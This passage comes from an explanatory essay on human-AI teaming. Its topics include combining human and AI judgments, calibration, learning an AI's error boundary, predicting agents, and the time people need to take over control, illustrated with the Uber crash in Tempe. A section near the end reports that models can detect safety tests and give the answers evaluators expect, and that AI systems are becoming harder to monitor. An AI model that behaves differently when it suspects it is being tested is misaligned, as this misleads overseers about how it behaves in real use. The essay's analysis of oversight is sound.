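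The way people use an AI can create shared errors. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from the AI, in random order and with short reasons. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. That drop would cut the score for perfect selection from 78% to about 72%. The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Still, if people are there to catch the AI's errors, their overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

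### The no free lunch theorem

It would be convenient to have a rule for combining two probabilities that never does much harm and sometimes helps. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that for yes-or-no questions there is essentially no such rule, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. Their theorem is that every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative. Its terms have precise meanings:

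- A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that takes each party's probability and returns yes or no. Averaging the probabilities and rounding is one example, and following the more confident party is another.
- A strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting with calibrated parties, it is right at least as often as the less accurate party. This is a low bar, since synergy means beating the more accurate one.
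- A strategy is non-collaborative if it always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

A small case shows how averaging can fail. Here are 17 cases:

| Cases | Truth | Person's chance of yes | AI's chance of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90%, right |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | 60%, wrong |
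| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70%, right |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person gives 80% in 15 cases, 12 of which are yes, and the AI gives 40% in five cases, two of which are yes. The person gets 14 right, the AI gets 15, and the average of their probabilities gets 14. If we add another 17 cases with the person's and the AI's columns swapped, each gets 29 of the 34 cases right, while the average gets 28, one fewer than either alone.

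The mistakes occur when one party gives 80% and the other gives 40%. Each party's number is calibrated on its own, but whenever these two occur together, the answer is no. The team can't tell this from the numbers alone, and following the more confident party would lead to the same mistakes.

The general proof builds on this idea. If a rule doesn't always follow the person, it departs from the person's answer at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which this departure is a mistake, so that the rule does worse than the person and no better than the AI. They construct a second set in the same way for a pair where the rule departs from the AI. When the two sets are combined, the rule does worse than both the person and the AI. A rule can avoid this only by never departing from one of them, or by doing so only when the other is certain.

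The theorem is about guarantees across all possible settings, so a rule that fails in a contrived setting might still work well in most hospitals. In the example, the loss is only one case in 34. The result also concerns the number of right answers. If the score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party.

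The exception for certainty suggests a modest kind of teamwork, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, a passenger who can see that the airport has closed might overrule an AI's prediction that a flight will leave on time. Being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee, because a person who is 95% sure may be wrong much more than 5% of the time in cases where the AI disagrees.

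Otherwise, the team needs something beyond calibration. Peng and colleagues identify two possibilities, independent errors and learning from past cases how the parties' predictions jointly relate to the truth. It is hard to ensure that a person and an AI make independent errors, which leaves learning. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes one version, in which a person and a model take turns revising their predictions. Under certain conditions, they quickly agree on a prediction more accurate than the ones they started with. The main condition is that each party's predictions stay calibrated given the other's latest prediction, a condition that fails in the 34 cases above.

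### What happens to calibration when people and AI combine

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens when two calibrated predictors are combined in common ways. Its results rely on a distinction between coarser and finer forms of calibration. If 30% of patients are ill, an AI that gives everyone a 30% chance is calibrated but not very useful. An AI that is also calibrated within each age group is more useful, and the finest form of calibration would be to give the right probability for every patient.

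Suppose a doctor privately sorts patients into a group with a 60% chance of illness and a group with a 95% chance, but only reports "ill" or "not ill". Software that combines the doctor's answer with the AI's probability can't distinguish which group an "ill" came from. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that even the best possible combination therefore loses the doctor's calibration, unless the AI's output separates the groups. The combination keeps the AI's calibration because the software receives the AI's full probabilities. In a simulation, the combined predictions matched the observed frequencies within the AI's groups, but missed them by an average of 9 to 14 percentage points within the person's groups.

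Another common method uses a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true answer, and multiplies as in the pooling example. It assumes that the person and the AI err independently. If the AI has already extracted everything it can from an image, adding the answer of a person who saw the same image makes the result overconfident. The best-calibrated version of a classifier never produced the best combination on the noisy photographs from Steyvers and colleagues. It did produce the best combination on pictures of skin lesions when the simulated "human" saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the AI could see.

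The alternative is delegation, where a selector assigns each case to either the person or the AI. Delegation preserves calibration because it doesn't change anyone's answer, but the result depends on how well the selector chooses. The best rule is to send a case to the person whenever they are more likely than the AI to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a calibrated selector achieves the lowest possible error if and only if it can distinguish between cases finely enough to identify the ones where the person is better.

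Choosing whichever of the two is more likely to be right may be impossible when the person has information the selector lacks. Suppose that, for some kind of case, the AI is right 70% of the time. A doctor who has treated the patient for years is right 90% of the time, and one who hasn't is right 40% of the time. If half of the doctors know their patient, doctors average 65%, so a selector with no information about which doctors those are should always choose the AI, and will be right 70% of the time. Using the doctor's answer when the doctor knows the patient, and the AI's otherwise, would raise that to 80%.

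These theorems assume perfect calibration, which people rarely have. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the delegation results only in small simulations. But the main findings describe failures that occur even with perfect calibration, so people with worse calibration are unlikely to avoid them.

### Who needs to know who is right

All of this requires information about whether the person or the AI is right in a given case. Neither accuracy nor calibration provides it, and without it the team can't benefit from the 100 cases that only the person gets right.

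The mathematics does not require a person to hold that information. In the photograph study, software combined the answers after learning from other images how people and classifiers erred. The participants never saw a classifier's answer, so they could not come to understand or trust it, yet pairs of one person and one classifier often outperformed both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers. A hospital could also decide in advance to assign children's X-rays to people and adults' X-rays to the AI, in which case only the policy's author would need to know the reason for the split.

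It still helps for the person to know whose judgment to use, since only the doctor in the delegation example can tell that a patient is familiar, and only the passenger can see the closed airport. Judging by the selectors that Shi and colleagues tried, software also has no general advantage in choosing between answers. To know when to overrule the AI, the doctor needs to know their own strengths and have some idea of the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

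## Comprehension: anticipating what the AI will do

A doctor who knows where an AI tends to go wrong can double-check those cases and accept its answers on the rest. Researchers can measure this kind of comprehension by showing people new cases and asking them to predict what the AI will do with each one and whether it will be right.

Predicting an AI's answers is a different skill from predicting its errors. Take the AI that gets 850 of 1,000 X-rays right, and suppose a senior radiologist knows the correct answer to all of them. If the radiologist always expects the AI to be right, they will predict 850 of its answers and seem to understand the system well. But they will anticipate none of its 150 errors, which are the only cases where a doctor should overrule it.

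Comprehension also differs from explanation, transparency and knowledge of the AI's inner workings, though people often hope these will produce it. An explanation gives reasons for an output, and transparency makes information about the system available. Someone could have plenty of both and still not know what the AI will do with the next case. They could also predict what it will do without knowing how it works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding how it cools. It also cites evidence that revealing how a model works can make people worse at predicting it.

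Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that some explanations describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that checking an explanation can take as long as doing the task from scratch.

An AI that acts over many steps can be easy to follow in one way and hard in another. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) distinguishes between explicable, predictable and legible behavior. Consider a robot that carries supplies down a hospital corridor to one of two wards. Its behavior is explicable if the staff can make sense of its movements as part of a delivery, and predictable if they can tell from what it has done so far how it will finish the job. It is legible if it shows early on which ward it is heading for, perhaps by keeping left long before a left turn. That might make the route slightly longer, so legible behavior can be less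 efficient.

### Knowing what the system is doing now

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley, who later chaired the National Academies committee, divided situation awareness into three levels:

1. perceiving what is there
2. understanding what it means
3. projecting what will happen next

A pilot might see the altimeter reading fall, understand that the aircraft is descending faster than planned, and realize that it will not clear the next ridge. Endsley calls the second of these levels "comprehension", but this section uses the word to mean anticipating what the AI will do, which is closer to the third. Mistakes at one level usually lead to mistakes at the next, so a pilot who misreads the altimeter will also be wrong about the ridge.

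Situation awareness is an understanding of what is happening now, while a mental model is a longer-lasting picture of how a system behaves. A person needs both, as Nadine Sarter and David Woods showed in their research on pilots who lose track of an autopilot's mode. An autopilot follows different rules in different modes, so the same input can have different effects. It can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

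In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators could not be certain why, but the most likely explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" while the autopilot was in a mode that treated this as 3,300 feet per minute. This was roughly four times as fast as they intended. The display showed "-33" in one mode and "-3.3" in the other.

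Mode confusion is a hard case for any account of comprehension because a crew could describe each mode perfectly and still mispredict the aircraft if they were wrong about which one was on. Sarter and Woods studied 20 experienced airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots coped with routine tasks, but unusual, urgent situations exposed gaps in their knowledge of the automation and their awareness of its mode.

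More training can fill gaps in knowledge, but people lose track of the mode partly because of how it is displayed. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that pilots would not mistake it for an angle. A user could similarly lose track of whether an AI agent is set to propose changes to a file or to make them.

### Learning where the AI goes wrong

Bansal and colleagues define an AI's error boundary as a function that returns true for inputs where the AI's output is correct and false otherwise. A user's mental model includes their own version of this function. Where the two differ, the user either accepts an incorrect output or overrules a correct one.

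Some boundaries are easier to learn than others, even when the AIs are equally accurate. Suppose two AIs each get 850 of 1,000 X-rays right, and the hospital has an old X-ray machine and a new one:

| | Cases | Errors, simple boundary | Errors, tangled boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, old machine | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Children, new machine | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Adults, old machine | 75 | 0 | 75 |
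| Adults, new machine | 775 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that a doctor can get any X-ray right by taking a slow second look, but only has time to recheck 150. With the first AI, the doctor soon notices that it fails on children and rechecks all 150 of their X-rays, so the team gets all 1,000 right.

The second AI fails on children with the new machine and on adults with the old one. A doctor who only pays attention to age will see that the AI fails on half of the children. Rechecking the children catches 75 errors and leaves the other 75, so the team scores 925. The doctor could reach 1,000 only by considering age and machine together. If the AI's errors followed no pattern, 150 rechecks would catch only 22 or 23 of them, and the team would score about 873.

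Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. Workers watched objects on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, because 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

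One worker faced a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that color didn't matter. After about 45 rounds, the worker made few mistakes. Even a simple boundary therefore took dozens of examples to learn, with immediate feedback on each.

Workers did better when the boundary was a single combination, such as "red and square", than when it was two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They generally did worse when the objects had more features. They could still learn the boundary if Marvin got some of the cases inside it right, as long as Marvin never failed outside it. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the cases inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half.

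That last result may partly reflect the payments. Outside the boundary, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers had little reason to accept it. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this probably also removed some honest workers who never found the boundary. Each condition had only about 25 workers before this exclusion.

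The game also differs greatly from a conversation with a language model, where a request can't be described by a short list of features and the user may never find out that an answer was wrong. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that make the team worse

Suppose the hospital replaces the AI that fails on children with a version that gets 900 of 1,000 X-rays right instead of 850. The new version is right about every child but wrong about 100 of the adults X-rayed on the new machine. The doctor, who hasn't heard about the change, still rechecks only the children and so catches none of the errors. The team now gets 900 X-rays right, down from 1,000, even though the AI has improved.

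In another study from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that more accurate updates can hurt teams in this way. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example above, compatibility would be 750 out of 850, or 88%. An update that only reduced errors on children from 150 to 100 would have the same accuracy but a compatibility of 100%, and the team would keep its perfect score.

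Developers can train a model to avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust it, though this may make the model somewhat less accurate overall. People who rarely use the AI, or who never learned when it tends to be wrong, have less to lose from an update that introduces such errors and might be better off with the more accurate model.

Telling people what has changed would also help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how an AI performs on different groups of cases and tell users the results. If the doctor were told that the AI often misses fractures in children, they would not have to learn this through mistakes. Some participants in the hotel review and bird photograph experiments saw descriptions like this. Such descriptions can help people spot the AI's failures and can also lead them to rely on it more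 where it is accurate. But developers can only describe the groups they thought to test, and a description of an old version can mislead users as much as the habits they formed while using it.

### When people can predict an algorithm

In January 2026, Popowski and colleagues tested whether people can anticipate only simple systems, using 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of the algorithms, with no information about how it worked. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

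The researchers' theory is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets these conditions:

- It is available, meaning that the concept behind it comes easily to mind. People expect a feed to use likes, but not the number of commas.
- It is compact, meaning that people can hold it in mind as one idea. "Engagement" can be compact even though it combines likes, views and reposts.
- It is aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. An algorithm that ranks posts by how caring they are is not aligned if it often misjudges them.

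Participants were right 85% of the time when an algorithm met all of these conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. The two groups did not overlap, as accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second.

An algorithm's computational complexity had surprisingly little effect on how well people could predict its output. People could predict how a large language model would rank posts by writing quality, because they could judge the writing themselves. Their predictions were close to chance for an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns, since hardly anyone thought to look at them. People tended to rely on familiar ideas about how algorithms work. Even when the algorithm didn't use likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44% of participants thought it did.

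Some participants made good predictions for the wrong reasons. One decided that the algorithm favored shorter posts and got 87% right, although the algorithm was using a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Short posts happened to do well on that ratio. Such a mental model stops working when the coincidence doesn't hold, so a good test of comprehension should include cases unlike the ones people learned from.

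The words "if and only if" are too strong for the evidence. If a person recognizes the concept and applies it just as the algorithm does, they will predict the algorithm's choices correctly almost by definition. The experiment mainly shows that people can often find the concept from examples alone, though its design made this fairly easy. The researchers mostly chose algorithms that clearly met or failed each condition, the algorithms never changed, and the posts in each pair came from opposite ends of the ranking. Predicting the order of two posts of similar quality would have been harder.

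Popowski and colleagues also say that predicting errors is a different task, for which people often need to know something about a system's internals. People can use a refrigerator to keep milk cold without understanding the compressor, but they probably need to understand it to predict when the refrigerator will break down. People predicted the writing-quality algorithm's output by judging the writing themselves. This works when the algorithm agrees with them, but it doesn't help them predict when it will disagree.

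### Overestimating a chatbot's good traits

Most people who use a chatbot want to know something vaguer than how it will rank two posts, such as whether it will be honest with them. In *Neural Transparency* (November 2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how it behaves. Before chatting with it, participants predicted how strongly it would show various traits.

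The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the internal activity of the model, a small version of Meta's Llama. For empathy, they recorded the model's activity as it responded with and without empathy, averaged each set of recordings, and took the difference as a direction associated with empathy. The score was how far a participant's system prompt pushed the model's activity in that direction.

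People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. Optimism could explain these errors, but not the largest one, which was to underestimate how serious the chatbots would be, because seriousness is neither good nor bad. People's predictions did rise and fall with the chatbots' scores, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do but misjudged the size of the effect.

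Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with the model's internal scores rather than with what the chatbots went on to say, so the study doesn't establish that people expected honest chatbots and got sycophantic ones. When they checked the scores against prompts written to show a trait to different degrees, the match was good for empathy, moderate for sycophancy and weak for hallucination, the measure behind "factual". They also had to convert people's ratings to a different scale, which may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

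About half of the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's scores before they started chatting. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behavior, and both groups ended up with similar chatbots. Those who saw the chart did report more trust in their chatbot, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. It is uncertain whether the chart caused this difference, since trust changed by a similar amount in both groups between the start and the end of the study.

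People trusted the chatbot more after seeing inside it, but there was no sign that they understood it better. If the chart did cause the rise in trust, that is a little worrying. The study didn't check whether people could predict the chatbot's behavior more accurately afterwards, which would have been the most direct test of whether this kind of transparency produces comprehension.

### What past behavior cannot reveal

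Someone who has watched an AI long enough to know exactly what it does in every familiar situation might still be unable to predict what it will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives how much an observer can infer in principle.

They assume that an AI has a world model, which represents what causes what, and chooses whichever action this model predicts will have the best results. They also assume that its world model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. An observer can't see the world model, so the observer has to consider every one that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues then define two degrees of predictability in a new environment:

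- An AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action.
- It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action except one.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and two in five patients have good blood pressure. Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, one that gives everybody good blood pressure. The table shows how many out of five patients the AI might expect each treatment to help:

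| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The two who already had good blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| The three who get it from the drug | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| All five | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

The data determine the first row but not the second, because nobody has ever seen those three patients with good blood pressure. The AI will choose B if its world model implies that B helps all five patients and A helps only one, but it will choose A if the model implies that A helps four and B helps two. Both models are consistent with everything the observer has seen, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

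The observer could, however, rule out A if four of the five patients already had good blood pressure, and A helped one of them while B helped all four. A would then help at most two of the five patients and B at least four, whatever the AI's world model implied about the fifth. With only two treatments, ruling out A also makes the AI strongly predictable. In general, an AI becomes easier to predict the more its new environment resembles what people have already watched it deal with.

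Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action. For example, a hospital might not mind which of four acceptable treatments an AI will choose, as long as it can predict that the AI won't choose a fifth, dangerous one.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any action, however much past behavior they have seen, if the AI learns only that something about the patients will be different, and not what. Prediction improves if the AI gets data on the new patients, or if observers have watched it in several environments, because fewer world models then fit what they have seen.

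The theorem covers every world model that fits the data, however bizarre, and a doctor who knows some pharmacology could reasonably dismiss many of them. Real AI systems may therefore be more predictable than in the worst case. But the main results also assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize and has enough data to know how often each action leads to each outcome. Ordinary users have neither. If the AI is pursuing something that only resembles its intended goal, the observer can rule out less.

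The result applies to people who can observe only a system's behavior. Evidence about the system's internals could narrow down which world models it might have, so this evidence may be useful in unfamiliar situations, even though people can do without it in familiar ones.

### When a model suspects a test

Much of what people know about an AI's rare or dangerous behavior comes from tests, because discovering it during real use, such as in a hospital, could harm people. Test results help users anticipate what the AI will do only if it behaves similarly when it isn't being tested, and a model that can recognize a test might behave differently.

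OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The models may then give the answers that evaluators expect, which would make the results a poor guide to what users will see.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes good results less informative, even though it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. If its behavior in tests is typical, its true rate of harmful behavior is very probably below about 0.3%. But suppose it suspected a test in 960 of those runs. Only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 harmless runs are compatible with a rate as high as 7%. Those 40 might also be unusual, perhaps because they were simpler tasks with fewer signs of a test.

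How often the model treats ordinary use as a possible test also matters. A driver who thinks that any car might be an unmarked police car will drive carefully all the time, so a driving test will give a fair impression of them. Tests would also give a fair impression of a model that treated ordinary use as a possible test just as often as it did real tests. But if the model can distinguish the two, users get different behavior from what testers saw.

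Testers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by giving the model realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can give a test away. Developers can also study how their models behave in real work, and OpenAI monitors its models during internal use. But monitoring may be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Someone who has worked with an AI every day for a year also has evidence from real work, and for routine tasks that evidence may be a better guide than any test. It is least useful for rare emergencies, which the person may never have seen the AI handle.

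## Timely control: stepping in before it is too late

Someone who can see that an AI is about to make a mistake still has to stop it in time. Timely control is easy to confuse with two weaker things: formal authority, which means the rules allow a person to step in, and a working stop mechanism, such as a brake or an off switch. A driver asleep at the wheel has both but can't brake in time to prevent a crash.

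*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a manager who has the final say on hiring but approves an AI's recommendations without assessing the candidates. The manager may have weeks to object, so more time would not help. But if the software delivered its assessments only after the selection had finished, even a diligent manager could not change the result.

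### The time budget

A person who has to step in goes through several stages, and each takes time. They can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time until the harm

The clock starts at the first sign of trouble. An action takes time to work, just as a car takes time to stop after the driver brakes. Subtracting this delay from the time until the harm gives the last moment when someone can still prevent it. The stages of a response can overlap, for example if a driver reaches for the brake while still working out what is in the road, so adding up their times gives a cautious estimate of the total time needed.

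The National Academies committee proposed a related measure for the AI. It divides the time the AI takes to resolve its uncertainty about a situation by the time available for deciding and acting. The committee wanted this ratio to stay well below 1. If an AI needs 8 seconds to work out what is happening and the harm is 10 seconds away, the ratio is 0.8. The AI finishes in time, but the person has 2 seconds left to respond.

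### A car at 30 metres a second

Most of the measurements come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, and then ask the driver to take over. Suppose such a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. If the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

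At full speed the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

| Warning before reaching the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | 2.9 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 210 metres | 4.9 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 300 metres | 7.9 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 450 metres | 12.9 seconds |

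*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to start steering, braking or pressing a button after a request or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which the car would travel 82 metres. An average driver would therefore have just enough time with a 5-second warning.

Takeover times vary widely around the average, though. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and varied more. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, whose takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car travels between 57 and 771 metres in that time. The University of Southampton's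 *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) suggests that designers consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

The drivers in that experiment were in no danger, so we can't conclude that some people need 25.7 seconds in an emergency. People who have plenty of time tend to use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, takeovers averaged 3.95 seconds when the situation wasn't urgent and 2.25 seconds when it was. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

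Some of the variation does reflect what drivers are able to do. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, or 40 metres at this speed. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a warning they could hear or feel than after one they could only see. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments that average several attempts may make people look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency.

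Takeover time also ends too early to show that the driver has control. It stops when the driver first turns the wheel or presses the brake, which a driver can do without understanding what is ahead. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often use 7 seconds, although one experiment found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation. In a sample of studies, the typical takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning was an average of 6 seconds longer. On these figures, most of the warning time is for what happens after the driver first steers or brakes.

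A warning can come too early, because a driver who is asked to take over long before any hazard is visible may assume it is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favor warnings that adapt to the driver, with more time for someone who is reading than for someone who is watching the road. The car would have to predict how long the driver will need to take over and then add a margin, but researchers have not yet established how large that margin should be.

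Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers that took an average of 1.14 seconds, but many of those drivers were probably testers who were already watching the road. An ordinary driver looking at a phone may be much slower.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

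| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian 107 metres ahead and labels them a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the label back to a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
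| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to a bicycle, and then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
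| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel at 39 miles an hour |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian early but took 4.4 seconds to recognize the danger. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the object's past positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. On the National Academies committee's measure, the ratio was 4.4 ÷ 5.6, or about 0.79. The 1-second delay raised it to 0.96, which left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond after the alarm.

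Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. If the software then calculated that it could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. This plan could work only if the operator was already watching the road.

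The operator had the formal authority and the duty to step in, and could have switched off the automated driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob or even unbuckling the seat belt. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator looked up with about 1 second left, too late to stop the car. At roughly 44 miles an hour, stopping in time would have required the hardest braking the road allowed, starting about 1.1 seconds before the impact.

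About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after the software announced that it was disengaging. An alarm at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before the impact, would have allowed a similar response, but the software had not yet identified a hazard.

A later warning might not have been enough. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. An operator who took 3 seconds again would have been too late, and one who took the 2.25 seconds typical of urgent takeovers would have started braking only a quarter of a second before the impact. In the last two seconds, automatic braking was a far better safeguard than a person. Starting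 1.4 seconds before the impact, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the others. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real car might have done worse.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. After the crash, it went back to two people and added a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on and removed the 1-second delay.

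### Why people who only watch respond late

The problem behind the crash goes beyond one careless operator. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means that people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. If a dangerous failure happened once in 10,000 trips, someone who made 73 trips would have a 99% chance of never seeing one. Those trips would make it seem safe to look away, and more reliable software would make it seem even safer.

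In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to step in when automation fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must also watch for failures and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for failures when hardly anything happens, and their skill at the task fades because the automation normally does it. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because automation tends to fail when conditions are difficult.

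Endsley and her colleague Esin Kiris found in a 1995 experiment that poor attention and lost skill aren't the whole explanation. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and the system later failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure, and people kept more of their awareness when they had more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. Someone can watch a screen for an hour and still understand the situation less well than if they had been doing the task.

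In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how much of a task to automate. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to do worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond helping people interpret information and chose actions for them.

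A team's average performance can improve while its ability to cope with a failure gets worse. Suppose automation cuts routine errors from 20 to 5 per 1,000 cases, but people now catch only two of its ten most dangerous failures instead of eight. An ordinary test without dangerous failures would show only the improvement.

The National Academies committee pointed out that making an AI more transparent helps only once a person is paying attention to it. The committee also reported that giving people part of the task improves their awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough. Switching back to manual control from time to time can keep people engaged and preserve their skills. However, it sacrifices some of the convenience that automation was meant to provide, and it can be dangerous if the person is busy when the switch happens.

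Sometimes there is too little time for any person to react, and it makes sense to have the machine step in instead. The US Air Force has a system that takes over a fighter aircraft when it detects that the pilot is about to fly into the ground. The committee credits the system with saving several lives but notes that pilots might become complacent about it too.

### The dispute over levels of automation

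Engineers often describe the division of control between people and machines with a scale of ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for robots that work underwater. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The middle of the scale matters most for timely control:

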